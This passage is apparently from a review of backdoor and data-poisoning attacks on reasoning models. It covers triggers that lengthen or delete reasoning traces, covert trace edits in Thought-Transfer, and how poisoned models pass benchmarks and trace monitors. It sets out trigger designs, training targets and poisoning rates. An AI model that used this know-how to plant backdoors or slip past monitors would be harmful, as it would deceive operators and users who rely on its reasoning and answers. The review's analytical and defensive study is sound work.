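Yi and colleagues varied the number of poisoned examples for the smallest DeepSeek model on GSM8K. They kept 100 clean examples and added between 15 and 100 poisoned ones at each of the two strengths. With 20 or more per strength, two triggers produced longer output than one, and the gap widened as they added more. At 20 per strength, 40 of the 140 examples were poisoned, or 29%. This test measures whether the model can tell one trigger from two, which is harder than writing more whenever a trigger is present, so an on-off backdoor might need fewer poisoned examples.

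Liu and colleagues kept the total at 500 and varied the poisoned share, using MATH-500 and their longer passage.

| Poisoned share of all training examples | Ratio, 7 billion parameters | Ratio, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.3 | 10.1 |
| 20% | 17.1 | 11.3 |
| 30% | 14.9 | 12.1 |
| 40% | 17.1 | 10.4 |

The backdoor worked at every poisoning rate Liu and colleagues tried. Even the smallest number of poisoned examples, 50, seemed to have the full effect, so the minimum needed could be far lower. They see a smoother rise with the poisoning rate in the larger model, but the ratio drops again at 40%, and with 15 questions per setting the whole pattern could easily be noise.

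The poisoning rate would need to be lower for the attack they have in mind, in which the attacker controls only a small part of someone else's data. Their main experiments poison 30% of the data, and every poisoned example begins its trace with thousands of tokens of the same text. Anyone who sorted the dataset by length or searched it for repeated passages would find them. Yi and colleagues' attacker publishes the finished model, and so can poison two thirds of the data without showing it to anyone.

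Li and colleagues found that about 23 poisoned examples, or 1% of the training set, were enough to make their summarisers write long summaries when the trigger appeared. That is closer to the amount a data contributor could add without being noticed. Across these three studies, the smallest number of poisoned examples tested or found sufficient ranged from about 20 to 50, while their share of the training set ranged from 1% to 29%. This suggests that the number of examples matters more than their share.

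This evidence is weak, however. Li and colleagues' poisoned examples only had to attach a new cue to something the models were already learning, and none of these experiments separates the number of poisoned examples from their share of the training data. Yi and colleagues held the number of clean examples fixed and Liu and colleagues held the total fixed, so the count and the share rose together in both. A proper test would keep 50 poisoned examples and add clean ones until the trigger stopped working.

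### Length triggers from reinforcement learning

Both groups claim to be first. Yi and colleagues present overthinking backdoors as an unexplored kind of attack. Liu and colleagues released their paper four months later and published it in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference, in March 2026. They call their attack the first backdoor designed to cause overthinking and don't cite Yi and colleagues. By date, Yi and colleagues have the better claim. Nobody seems to have independently replicated either result, so the figures above for each attack come from a single group's experiments.

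An earlier paper, *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), used reinforcement learning to implant a trigger that makes a model's replies longer, though those replies had no reasoning trace. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a reward scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. An attacker who can influence the reward therefore doesn't have to write any long responses.

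The reward in their experiment came from human preferences. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to assign each answer a score R, such that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is

e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

Wang, Wu and colleagues imagined a dishonest annotator who reverses 5% of the comparisons. They picked questions containing the word "How" for which the original annotator had preferred the shorter answer, and switched the label to the longer one. They avoided pairs whose answers a clean reward model scored very differently, to limit the damage to the model's safety training.

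After training, the poisoned model, which has seven billion parameters, wrote an average of 81 tokens in reply to "How" questions and 71 in reply to others, a ratio of 1.14. The clean control model averaged 65 and 62, a ratio of 1.05. The poisoned model's replies to other questions were also 14% longer than the clean model's, so much of the effect did not depend on the trigger. Wang, Wu and colleagues attribute the weak result to the indirectness of the method, since the flipped labels affect the model that writes the replies only through the reward model.

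Reinforcement learning can also reward a model based on an automatic check of its answer. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of training to implant a trigger, but the trigger changed the content of the responses, not their length.

*SlowBA* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to lengthen the reasoning of an agent with three billion parameters. The agent receives a screenshot and an instruction, reasons in writing, and then chooses an action such as a click. The trigger is a pop-up notification in the screenshot, of a kind common on websites.

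They trained it in two stages, with a poisoning rate of 10% in each. The first was supervised fine-tuning on triggered screenshots, with reasoning that another model had padded out. The second was reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on the length |y| of the response:

- with the trigger, r = α|y|/8192
- without the trigger, r = 0 if |y| is below β · 8192
- without the trigger, r = −|y|/8192 if |y| is at or above that limit

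Here 8,192 tokens is the maximum length, and Li, Lan and colleagues set α to 2 and β to 1/8. The agent gets more reward for every extra token when the pop-up is present, and loses reward for responses of 1,024 tokens or more when it is absent. The researchers then left out each stage in turn and measured the average response length on web pages.

| Training | Tokens with trigger | Tokens without trigger | Length ratio |
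|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage only | 830 | 779 | 1.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 139 | 129 | 1.1 |
| Both stages | 722 | 158 | 4.6 |

After the supervised stage alone, the agent wrote long responses whether or not there was a pop-up. This is expected under Yi and colleagues' explanation, because every example in that stage had the trigger and the model had no contrast to learn from. Li, Lan and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning can't separate the two cases well. Yi and colleagues' results suggest that it can if the training set includes clean examples.

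Reinforcement learning alone probably failed for a different reason. It can only reinforce responses that the model produces, and an agent that usually writes about 130 tokens will rarely produce a very long one. The supervised stage supplied the long responses, and the reward then taught the agent when to use them. Raising β to 1/2, so that the penalty began only at 4,096 tokens, cut the increase in length on web pages from 359% to 174%.

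With both stages, the length ratio was 3.6 on desktop screens and 2.8 on Android. A seven-billion-parameter version had a ratio of 3.4 on web pages. The smaller agent wrote 4.6 times as many tokens on web pages but took only 67% more time per response. Its reward had no term for choosing the right action, and it chose correctly there 49% of the time with the pop-up and 63% without it.

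## Triggers that cut reasoning short or change its style

A trigger can also stop a model from reasoning at all. *BoT* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) described such a backdoor five months before Yi and colleagues released their lengthening attack. The backdoored models answered immediately when a question ended with the trigger "What do you think?" and otherwise reasoned as usual.

One problem in their later work is to find the first term above 125 in the sequence 0, 1, 1, 3, 6, 9, 27, …, which is made by alternately adding and multiplying by 1, then 2, then 3, and so on. The next terms are 31, 124 and 129, so the answer is 129. When the trigger was present, a backdoored model with 1.5 billion parameters produced an empty reasoning trace and gave 27 as the first term greater than 125.

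### The markers around the trace

A reasoning model's output has a fixed order: an opening marker, the reasoning trace, a closing marker, and the answer. Software uses the markers to separate the trace from the answer, for example to hide the trace from the user.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues showed in *To Think or Not to Think* that the markers also control whether the model reasons. They added both markers to the end of the prompt, so the model started from an empty, closed reasoning trace. Seven unmodified reasoning models then skipped their reasoning on at least 90% of the problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and their accuracy fell sharply. Zhu and colleagues call this the unthinking vulnerability. In the models' training data, an answer follows every closed trace, so an answer is the most likely continuation after a closing marker, even when the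 trace is empty.

Users can't normally put markers in that position, because the service's own template writes that part of the prompt. The attacker instead trains the model to write the empty pair itself. *Unthinking Vulnerability of Large Reasoning Models* (Wu, 2025), a talk by one of the researchers, describes the backdoor as a shortcut between the trigger and the two markers. A week after releasing DeepSeek-R1, its developers changed the template to end every prompt with the opening marker, to force the model to reason. The attack still worked when Zhu and colleagues trained the smallest model to write the closing marker immediately, and the model skipped its trace on 99.4% of triggered problems.

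The same weakness lets an attacker suppress reasoning without a backdoor. Zhu and colleagues searched for a ten-token string that, when placed after a question, made an unmodified model as likely as possible to write the empty pair. The search swapped tokens one at a time and kept the swap that helped most. It took about 8 rounds for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 170 for a 32-billion-parameter one. In four DeepSeek models, strings optimised on 10 questions also worked on 92% to 98% of 490 others. So finding a phrase that switches off a model's reasoning doesn't prove that someone planted it.

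### Linking the trigger to an empty trace

Here o and c are the opening and closing markers, and x, t, r and a are still the prompt, trigger, trace and answer. In supervised fine-tuning, a clean example pairs x with the target o r c a, while a poisoned example pairs x ⊕ t with o c a. The targets first differ right after the opening marker, where the model either starts to reason or closes the trace. The model has to learn only that choice, whereas designs that lengthen the trace have to teach it to produce hundreds or thousands of tokens of padding.

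Zhu and colleagues also used direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. One response in each pair is preferred and the other rejected:

| Prompt | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| x | o r c a | o c a |
| x ⊕ t | o c a | o r c a |

For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, the standard DPO loss is

−log σ(β[log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))])

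Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a response, and π₀ is the probability that the original model assigned to it. The logistic function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling factor, which Zhu and colleagues set to 0.1. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of w relative to l. Both responses contain the same answer, so each pair teaches the model only whether to reason. DPO directly compares two responses to the same prompt, unlike supervised fine-tuning, where the model has to learn the contrast from separate examples.

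*BoT* poisoned 200 examples, half of the training set. The table shows the share of triggered prompts on which each model left its reasoning trace empty, and the mean length of its whole output in tokens, without and with the trigger.

| Model | Fine-tuning: empty traces | Fine-tuning: length | DPO: empty traces | DPO: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 97.7% | 1,487 → 18 | 100% | 1,898 → 197 |
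| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 94.6% | 2,179 → 273 | 99.8% | 1,831 → 641 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 92.9% | 1,900 → 70 | 96.9% | 1,743 → 415 |
| Marco-o1 (7B) | 97.4% | 904 → 9 | 100% | 1,185 → 25 |
| QwQ (32B) | 94.7% | 1,212 → 10 | 97.6% | 1,510 → 13 |

The length ratio ranged from 0.008 to 0.13 after supervised fine-tuning and from 0.009 to 0.35 after DPO. Without the trigger, the models still wrote a trace on at least 96% of prompts. Zhu and colleagues call this share "clean accuracy", although it doesn't measure whether answers are correct. Accuracy without the trigger stayed close to the original model's in most of their tests. QwQ had the largest drop, from 50% of the AIME problems to 33% after supervised fine-tuning, a difference of five problems out of 30.

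The wording of the trigger probably contributes very little to the effect. When Zhu and colleagues told unmodified models to "answer directly without thinking", the DeepSeek models and QwQ always reasoned anyway, so the trigger "What do you think?" is unlikely to stop them. This is less certain for Marco-o1, because it followed the instruction on 56% of prompts and Zhu and colleagues published no results for unmodified models given the trigger itself.

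*To Think or Not to Think* also tested a string of 20 random tokens as the trigger, which the models learned more easily than the ordinary phrase "What do you think?". With training sets of 400 examples, poisoning 10% was enough to make two DeepSeek models skip the reasoning every time the random string appeared. With the ordinary phrase, the success rate in the smallest model dropped below 80% when less than 20% of the examples were poisoned. But the filter ONION caught most of the random strings and only 7% of the prompts with the ordinary phrase. It would probably also have missed Yi and colleagues' trigger for lengthening the reasoning, which uses the same wording.

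The attack is also cheap. Supervised fine-tuning of the seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model took nine minutes on one consumer graphics card.

### What a skipped trace costs in accuracy

In *BoT*, accuracy fell sharply when the trigger made the model skip its reasoning trace. After supervised fine-tuning, DeepSeek-R1-7B solved 94% of grade-school problems without the trigger and 15% with it. Its accuracy also fell from 93% to 25% on the competition problems of MATH-500, from 53% to 17% on AIME, and from 32% to 13% on a set of programming problems. This backdoor fails the requirement that triggered answers be about as accurate as a clean model's. Zhu and colleagues didn't intend it to meet that requirement, because their attacker wants to make the model unreliable.

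They sorted mathematics problems into four levels of difficulty and report an exception for easy ones. The trigger reduced the same model's accuracy by only 3.2% on "basic" problems, compared with 82.7% on "expert" ones (both relative to its accuracy without the trigger). This is hard to reconcile with the grade-school result. If the model normally solves about 95% of basic problems, it would still solve about 92% with the trigger, and then at most one in six of the grade-school problems could be basic. The basic group probably consists of problems that need a single step. Even the jigsaw question takes four steps, which a model that replies in 18 tokens has no room to write out.

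The losses in *To Think or Not to Think* were much smaller on MATH-500. The paper reports them as percentage changes from the original model, and the table converts those for supervised fine-tuning into accuracies and output lengths. Each cell shows the original model's result, followed by the backdoored model's result with the trigger.

| Model | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME accuracy |
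|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 93% → 67% | 3,298 → 389 | 57% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 95% → 63% | 3,594 → 395 | 67% → 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 97% → 70% | 3,498 → 391 | 69% → 17% |
| QwQ (32B) | 95% → 67% | 4,351 → 368 | 73% → 13% |
| Marco-o1 (7B) | 72% → 17% | 1,317 → 28 | 23% → 7% |

Without a reasoning trace, the first four models still solved about two thirds of the problems in MATH-500, but at most one in six of those in AIME, which is harder.

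The improvement over *BoT* probably comes from the training data. In *BoT*, every model learned from the same examples, and DeepSeek-R1-7B replied to triggered prompts with little more than a bare answer. For the later experiments, Zhu and colleagues trained all the models except Marco-o1 on responses from DeepSeek-R1-32B. DeepSeek models tend to repeat their working in the reply after the trace ends, so removing the trace can leave a short worked solution. The backdoored models' replies, at nearly 400 tokens, are long enough to contain one. Marco-o1, which learned from the original examples in both papers, wrote 28 tokens and lost three quarters of its accuracy.

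The DPO results give some further support. On MATH-500, DPO shortened the output more than supervised fine-tuning did in seven of the eight models that Zhu and colleagues tested, and it lowered accuracy more in all eight. But length can't be the whole explanation, because in *BoT* the DPO version of DeepSeek-R1-7B wrote longer replies than the supervised fine-tuned version and was no more accurate. The two papers also used different training settings.

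A shorter trace doesn't have to reduce accuracy if it ends at the right moment. Zhu and colleagues used the same vulnerability to build a harmless tool. A small model (GPT-4o-mini) reads the trace every 200 tokens and inserts the closing marker once it judges the reasoning sufficient. On MATH-500, the tool cut the output of four DeepSeek models by 69% to 74%, and their accuracy rose slightly. An attacker might therefore be able to plant a trigger that shortens traces and leaves most answers correct, but Zhu and colleagues trained only triggers that remove the trace entirely.

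It is difficult to judge when to stop the reasoning, as one of the paper's own examples shows. The problem defines p as the sum of 1/k² and q as the sum of 1/k³ over all positive integers k, and asks for the sum of 1/(j + k)³ over all positive j and k. The model had correctly worked out that each total n = j + k occurs n − 1 times when the monitor ended its reasoning. It then answered q(p − 1), which the paper marks as correct. The sum of (n − 1)/n³ is actually p − q, or about 0.44, while q(p − 1) is about 0.78, so the monitor stopped the model a step too early. One marking error is weak evidence about the overall scores.

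### Nothing to read, but easy to count

Operators can read a model's trace to find out why it gave an answer. Hu and colleagues point out that this kind of attack evades any defence that looks for inconsistencies or harmful logic in the reasoning, because there is no reasoning to examine. In the sequence example, the trace would be empty, so a reader would find no faulty step to explain the wrong number.

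Counting the tokens between the markers would reveal the problem immediately, because the count is zero. The length of the whole output is a weaker signal. After DPO, the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model left 99.8% of its triggered traces empty but still wrote 641 tokens on average, about a third of its usual output. Nearly all of that text must have been in the reply.

An empty trace is suspicious only if the service reasons about every question. Zhu and colleagues' monitoring tool can also close the trace before it begins if a question looks easy, and a service that did this would record many legitimate empty traces. To distinguish these from triggered ones, the operator would need to compare questions of similar difficulty.

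### Changing the style of the trace

A style trigger would change the language, tone, layout, persona or solution method of a reasoning trace without changing the answer. For example, a certain phrase might make a model reason in French instead of English, or solve an equation by trial and error instead of algebra.

None of the attacks described so far attempted this. Hu and colleagues' survey has a category for backdoors that disrupt the reasoning process, but the only attack it describes there is Zhu and colleagues', which makes the model skip the trace. A style trigger would probably work, because supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of whatever text the attacker pairs with the trigger. But the results on length don't show how many poisoned examples it would take, whether the style would also appear on ordinary prompts, or whether the answers would stay correct. A model may well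 solve problems less reliably in another language or by an unfamiliar method.

A test for changes in style would need the same clean control as a test for length, but it would score the style of each trace. A program can easily score some styles, such as the language a trace is written in, but a human or a model would have to judge tone and persona.

Researchers have used style as the trigger instead. In *Poison with Style*, the formatting of a developer's code triggers the model to write code with a security flaw. The poisoned models produced vulnerable code 95% of the time when they detected the chosen formatting. Editor plug-ins apply formatting automatically, so developers could supply this trigger without typing anything unusual. Hu and colleagues list older attacks triggered by the prompt's writing style or sentence structure.

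### Altered traces with correct answers

Work on poisoned datasets shows that an attacker can change what a trace contains without touching the answer. Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026), in *Thought-Transfer*, imagine an attacker who takes a public collection of reasoning examples and republishes it with some of the traces altered. If each example has a question q, a trace r and a final response a, the new dataset is

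D′ = {(q, r*, a) for the altered examples} ∪ {(q, r, a) for the rest}

where r* is the altered trace. The questions and the correct final answers stay exactly as they were. The altered traces also keep their original line of reasoning, with the attacker's material woven into it.

The planted behaviour then appears on a subject that the training data doesn't cover. In one example, the attacker alters reasoning traces about organic chemistry, and the trained model later recommends a particular product when asked about online privacy. Other versions introduced a conceptual error or insecure code. In experiments on models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the attack succeeded on more than 70% of the targeted questions. It uses no trigger phrase, although the targeted subject plays a similar role.

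Checking the answers in this dataset would reveal nothing wrong, because they are all the original ones. Zhu, Yi, Liu and their respective colleagues also kept the correct answers in their poisoned examples, so their datasets would pass the same check. Someone could still find those examples by the repeated trigger or the unusual trace length, but *Thought-Transfer* has no trigger phrase to search for. Chaudhari and colleagues say that earlier attacks with high success rates relied on wrong answers in the poisoned examples, which makes them easier to catch, but that claim is too broad given these three datasets.

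Testing the finished model on standard benchmarks would be misleading, because training on the poisoned data improved results by 10% to 15% on MATH-500, AIME and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A developer who chose datasets by benchmark score would have good reason to keep this one. The gain presumably comes from the sound reasoning still in the traces.

That leaves the traces themselves to inspect, but each often runs to thousands of tokens, and a collection can contain tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Chaudhari and colleagues found that filtering by perplexity didn't work. They also had language models grade the traces, which caught some of the altered ones, but only at settings that also threw out a substantial share of the clean ones.

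This attack changes the model's replies on the targeted subject, so it isn't a style trigger. But it suggests a difficulty in building one, because a habit planted in traces on one subject can spread to others. The attacker would probably need plenty of clean examples to confine a new style to prompts with the trigger.

### A standing habit in generated code

In July 2026, Digital Trends described a test by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep. She fine-tuned an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, to switch its JavaScript coding conventions, which are style rules such as how to write variable names. The model switched even after being explicitly told not to.

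Code normally runs the same way under either naming style, so a test of what the program does would miss the change. The result resembles a style trigger in that respect, but the habit Paxton-Fear planted needed no trigger and affected the finished code, not a reasoning trace. A developer who had asked for the other naming style could see the problem by reading the code.

She then trained the model to write code that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. This took ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100. Digital Trends describes it as a backdoor but mentions no trigger. Larger models were easier to compromise in her tests. Zhu and colleagues had seen a slight difference in the opposite direction in *BoT*, where the trigger worked on 98% of prompts in the smallest DeepSeek model and 93% in the largest. In their later experiments, it worked almost every time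 in both.

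## Whether the answers stay correct

A backdoored model has two accuracy scores. Untriggered accuracy is the share of ordinary questions it answers correctly, which any standard benchmark measures. Triggered accuracy is the share it answers correctly when the trigger is present, which a benchmark measures only if its questions happen to contain the trigger. Liu and colleagues and Yi and colleagues claim that their backdoors leave the answers correct, which is a claim about triggered accuracy. Their own tables support it for only some models. In Liu and colleagues' smaller models, the trigger makes many answers wrong, and in Yi and colleagues' models it often raises accuracy.

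### Large losses in small models

Liu and colleagues report how much accuracy changed relative to a clean model, but not the accuracies themselves. Their appendix defines each change as a difference in pass@1, the share of questions on which the model's first answer is correct, so the figures should be percentage points. The table shows the changes in triggered accuracy, rounded to whole points, for the shorter and longer versions of the memorized passage.

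| Model | MATH-500, shorter | MATH-500, longer | GSM8K, shorter | GSM8K, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | −21 | −37 | −44 | −82 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | −14 | −8 | −27 | −5 |
| OpenR1-7B | 0 | −9 | 0 | −27 |
| Light-R1-7B | −13 | −23 | −40 | −86 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | +5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0 | −8 | 0 | 0 |

The negative numbers must be losses, although the formula in the appendix subtracts the backdoored model's accuracy from the clean model's, which would make them improvements. If the smallest model's 82-point change on GSM8K were an improvement, its clean version could have solved at most 18% of the problems. Tan, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Zero-Step Thinking*, measured 86% for the original model, and *AdaptThink* (2025) reports 79%.

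Even if the figures were relative changes, the worst results would hardly look better, because a relative loss of 86% would mean the model kept about one in seven of its correct answers.

On average, the trigger lowered accuracy by 27 points in the four smaller models and by 0.3 points in the two larger ones. Without the trigger, the smaller models' accuracy differed from that of the clean models by about 2 points on average.

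Liu and colleagues' discussion does not match these results. They write that the 1.5-billion-parameter model showed some instability, citing a change of +4.95, and add that such deviations "never result in critical failure or attack collapse". In their table, +4.95 is for the 14-billion-parameter model, and it is the only gain there. The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost between 21 and 82 points. The AAAI version has the same error and omits the appendix, so its readers can't see how many questions the test used.

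The abstract reports traces more than 17 times as long on MATH-500 with no effect on the consistency of the output. This result holds for one model, the 14-billion-parameter one, which had a ratio of 17.1 and no measured change in accuracy. The smallest model had a slightly higher ratio, 17.6, but its accuracy fell by 37 points. The experiments measured average accuracy, not whether each answer stayed the same, so "consistency" is too strong a word.

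Liu and colleagues suggest that very long traces overload the smaller models or fragment their attention. Something like this seems likely, because the model has to recite thousands of tokens about no particular problem and then return to the question, which a small model may do badly. Three of the four smaller models lost more accuracy with the longer passage, but the fourth, DeepSeek-R1-7B, lost less. DeepSeek-R1-7B also lost 12 to 29 points when they trained it on nine or twelve copies of the solution, compared with at most 7 points for three or six. Liu and colleagues recommend shorter passages for the smallest model, but publish no accuracies for those passages.

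### How much a small test can show

The size of the test determines which of these changes mean anything. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n questions is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 8 points, either way, so the model's true accuracy could plausibly be from 72% to 88%. A second model that scored 77% or 83% might be equally accurate. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either way would take about 1,500 questions.

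Yi and colleagues used 100 questions per dataset. Liu and colleagues used 15, for which the same formula gives about 20 points either way. Each of those 15 answers is worth 6.7 points, and many of their figures are whole multiples of that. Others look like fractions of 13 or 14 (−7.69 is a drop of one thirteenth and −85.71 a drop of twelve fourteenths), probably because Liu and colleagues screened out some runs. The screening could have hidden some losses in accuracy, since a degenerate trace is more likely than a normal one to end in a wrong answer.

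The losses of more than 80 points are far too large to be chance, but a change of 8 or 14 points may come from only one or two questions. When Liu and colleagues raised the poisoning rate from 10% to 40% of all training examples, the triggered accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500 changed by +14, 0, −8 and then 0 points, which shows no sensible trend. The zero changes measured for the larger models are encouraging for an attacker, but a real loss of several points could easily have gone unnoticed.

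### Gains in models that had lost accuracy

In Yi and colleagues' experiments, the trigger raised accuracy most on MATH-500. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH-500. The column for the original models comes from Zhu and colleagues' tests, described in the previous section, and the other columns come from Yi and colleagues.

| Model | Original model | Clean control, no trigger | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, one trigger | Backdoored, two triggers |
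|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 93 | 38 | 45 | 61 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 95 | 44 | 42 | 72 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 97 | 49 | 46 | 69 | 76 |
| Marco-o1 (7B) | 72 | 32 | 32 | 64 | 61 |
| QwQ (32B) | 95 | 47 | 49 | 78 | 78 |

Two triggers raised the backdoored models' accuracy by 19 to 30 points over their untriggered scores. QwQ rose from 49% to 78%, which is well beyond chance even with only 100 questions. The word "TODO" didn't raise accuracy by itself, since the clean controls scored between 28% and 50% on the same triggered prompts.

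The triggers had much less effect on scores on the other datasets. On GSM8K, two triggers raised DeepSeek-R1-7B from 66% to 80%, but the other four models stayed within 2 points of their untriggered scores. On CoT-Flan, no model moved by more than 3 points. Yi and colleagues report large gains over the clean controls on CoT-Flan, such as 86% for the backdoored QwQ with two triggers against 58% for its control. The backdoored QwQ also scored 86% without a trigger, so the training must have caused that gain. In an ordinary evaluation on CoT-Flan, without triggers, it would have scored well above its clean control, which got 52%.

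Yi and colleagues attribute the gains to test-time scaling, the tendency of models to answer more accurately when they do more computation on a question. Other research partly supports this explanation. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes accuracy as rising with reasoning length to a peak and then falling. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) reports that a seven-billion-parameter model prompted to write answers of various lengths made the fewest errors on GSM8K and MATH-500 at an intermediate length. A trigger that lengthens reasoning should therefore help a model whose reasoning is too short.

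Fine-tuning on short traces cut the accuracy of Yi and colleagues' clean control by more than half, and the trigger restored some of the lost accuracy. The control scored 38% on MATH-500 with 272 tokens per response. For the original DeepSeek-R1-7B, Tan and colleagues measured 93% with an average of 4,100 tokens, *AdaptThink* reports 90% with 3,674, and *Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports above 92%.

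Different groups ran the tests, so stricter marking could explain part of the gap between 93% and 38%. It is unlikely to explain the gain from the trigger, because that gain appeared in a single group's results on the same benchmark.

The short traces don't explain the whole loss either. Tan and colleagues tested the original model with its reasoning switched off, and it still solved 78% of MATH-500 with 781 tokens and 88% of GSM8K with 268. With two triggers, the backdoored version wrote more but solved only 64% of MATH-500 with 859 tokens and 80% of GSM8K with 458. So fine-tuning seems to have damaged the model in some way that the extra tokens couldn't make up for.

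DeepSeek-Chat, the teacher model, wrote the extra checks in the poisoned examples, while the clean control was trained only on the datasets' original terse solutions. The backdoored models were therefore trained on more worked mathematics, and some of it was probably better. This could also help explain why QwQ and Marco-o1 did so well on CoT-Flan without the trigger.

Two further tests on GSM8K are broadly consistent with the idea that the trigger helps weak models most. When a system prompt asked for concise solutions, two triggers raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-7B from 63% to 77% and that of the 14-billion-parameter version from 70% to 80%, while the 32-billion-parameter version scored 86% with and without them. In the models trained with up to three triggers and tested with four, accuracy rose slightly and then levelled off.

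Testing whether redundant checks preserve accuracy in a reasoning model that fine-tuning hasn't damaged would require fine-tuning on full-length traces, confirming that the clean control still scores above 90% on MATH-500, and then comparing answers with and without the trigger. Neither group did this for redundant checks. Accuracy would probably change little in either direction. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) examined five reasoning models and located the earliest step at which each model's provisional answer matched its final one. Between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens came after that step, mostly spent on rechecking, rephrasing and deriving the result again. Since reasoning models already write so much text that doesn't change their answers, a trigger that adds more of it may well leave accuracy intact. A long passage placed before the solution can reduce accuracy, as it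 did in Liu and colleagues' smaller models.

### Why an accuracy test passes a poisoned model

Light-R1-7B is the clearest case. With the longer passage, its accuracy on GSM8K fell by 86 points when the trigger was present and didn't change at all when it was absent. If a share f of the test questions contains the trigger, the measured accuracy is

A = (1 − f)A₀ + fA₁

where A₀ is the untriggered accuracy and A₁ the triggered one. A standard benchmark almost certainly contains no request to "painstakingly reexamine your ratiocinations", so f is zero and A₁ has no effect on the score. Even if one question in 500 did contain the phrase, a fall of 86 points in A₁ would lower the score by 0.17 points. At one question in 20 it would lower the score by 4.3 points, which is still within the margin of error of a 100-question test.

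Adding the trigger to every question in an accuracy test would expose the backdoor in Light-R1-7B, but the tester would need to know the trigger. Even with the trigger added, the 14-billion-parameter model would pass with its accuracy apparently intact, and Yi and colleagues' models would mostly score as well as before or better. Accuracy tests measure only whether the final answer is correct, regardless of how many tokens the model used to reach it.

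A developer might reject Yi and colleagues' models because of their ordinary benchmark scores, without knowing about the trigger. The backdoored DeepSeek-R1-7B scores 45% on MATH-500 and the original about 93%, so anyone who compared them would probably choose another model. The comparison with a clean control doesn't show this loss, because the same kind of fine-tuning had weakened the control too. An attacker who wants people to download the model would have to avoid the loss, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that this is possible. If their figures are percentage points, the clean version of their smallest model must have solved at least 82% of the GSM8K problems in order to lose 82 points, and the original model scores about 82%. The poisoned version's untriggered accuracy was within 3 points of the clean version's.

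## Monitoring the reasoning trace

An operator who records a model's reasoning traces can check them for signs of a length trigger while the service is running. Live traffic has an advantage over a benchmark because some requests may contain the trigger. A monitor can count the tokens in each trace, measure its writing style, or judge whether its steps make sense. All three methods are difficult because normal reasoning also varies widely in length and is often redundant.

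### Counting tokens

The simplest monitor follows the average trace length from day to day. If a share f of requests carries the trigger and the length ratio is R, the backdoor multiplies the average by

1 + f(R − 1)

The earlier formula for total cost also applies to average trace length. If 1% of requests contain the trigger (f = 1%), a trigger that makes traces 3 times as long (R = 3) raises the average by 2%, and one that makes them 40 times as long (R = 40) raises it by 39%. An operator would probably investigate the larger rise and ignore the smaller one. A trigger that shortens traces is just as easy to miss, since the average can't fall by more than f even if every triggered trace is empty.

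A busy service could measure a 2% rise in average trace length quite precisely. If the standard deviation of trace length is as large as the mean, the average over n requests has a relative standard error of 1/√n, or 0.1% for a million requests. The main obstacle is explaining the rise, because the mix of questions also changes. A new customer with a lot of programming problems could easily move the average by more than 2%.

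Checking traces one at a time avoids the dilution, but hard questions then cause false alarms. In Yi and colleagues' backdoored models, responses to commonsense and logic questions with two triggers averaged 272 to 281 tokens, while responses to MATH-500 problems with no trigger averaged 236 to 269. A fixed limit low enough to catch the triggered commonsense questions would also flag a large share of the untriggered MATH-500 problems. But responses to commonsense questions without a trigger averaged only 62 to 87 tokens, so the triggered ones stand out when the monitor compares them with questions of similar difficulty.

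An invented example shows how much this comparison helps. Suppose the logarithm of trace length follows a normal distribution, and one standard deviation is a factor of 4 across all questions but a factor of 2 among questions of similar difficulty. The monitor flags any trace at least as long as the median triggered one, so it catches half of the triggered traces. The table gives the share of untriggered traces that it also flags.

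| Comparison group | R = 3 | R = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 21% | 0.4% |
| Questions of similar difficulty | 6% | about 1 in 20 million |

For R = 40, the operator could set a much lower limit. Flagging traces at eight times the usual length for their difficulty would catch 99% of the triggered traces and only 0.13% of the untriggered ones. For R = 3, no limit works well. The one in the table misses half of the triggered traces and flags 6% of the untriggered ones, which is far too many for people to inspect.

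Liu and colleagues' long passage had a much larger length ratio on easy questions than on hard ones, so easy questions are the best place to look for a backdoor of this kind.

Judging whether a trace is too long requires an estimate of the task's difficulty. *Inducing Overthink* (2026), which describes a way of writing prompts that cause excessive reasoning, recommends token limits for each user or session that adjust to an estimate of how complex the reasoning needs to be. That estimate shouldn't come from the suspect model, because the backdoor may already affect its trace lengths. A separate estimator could also go wrong if it reads the trigger. It might rate a task as more demanding because the prompt includes a request to "painstakingly reexamine your ratiocinations", and the monitor would then allow a longer trace.

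Running the same prompt many times controls for difficulty exactly. *Know When to Stop* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more briefly, does this with a z-score:

z = (L − m)/s

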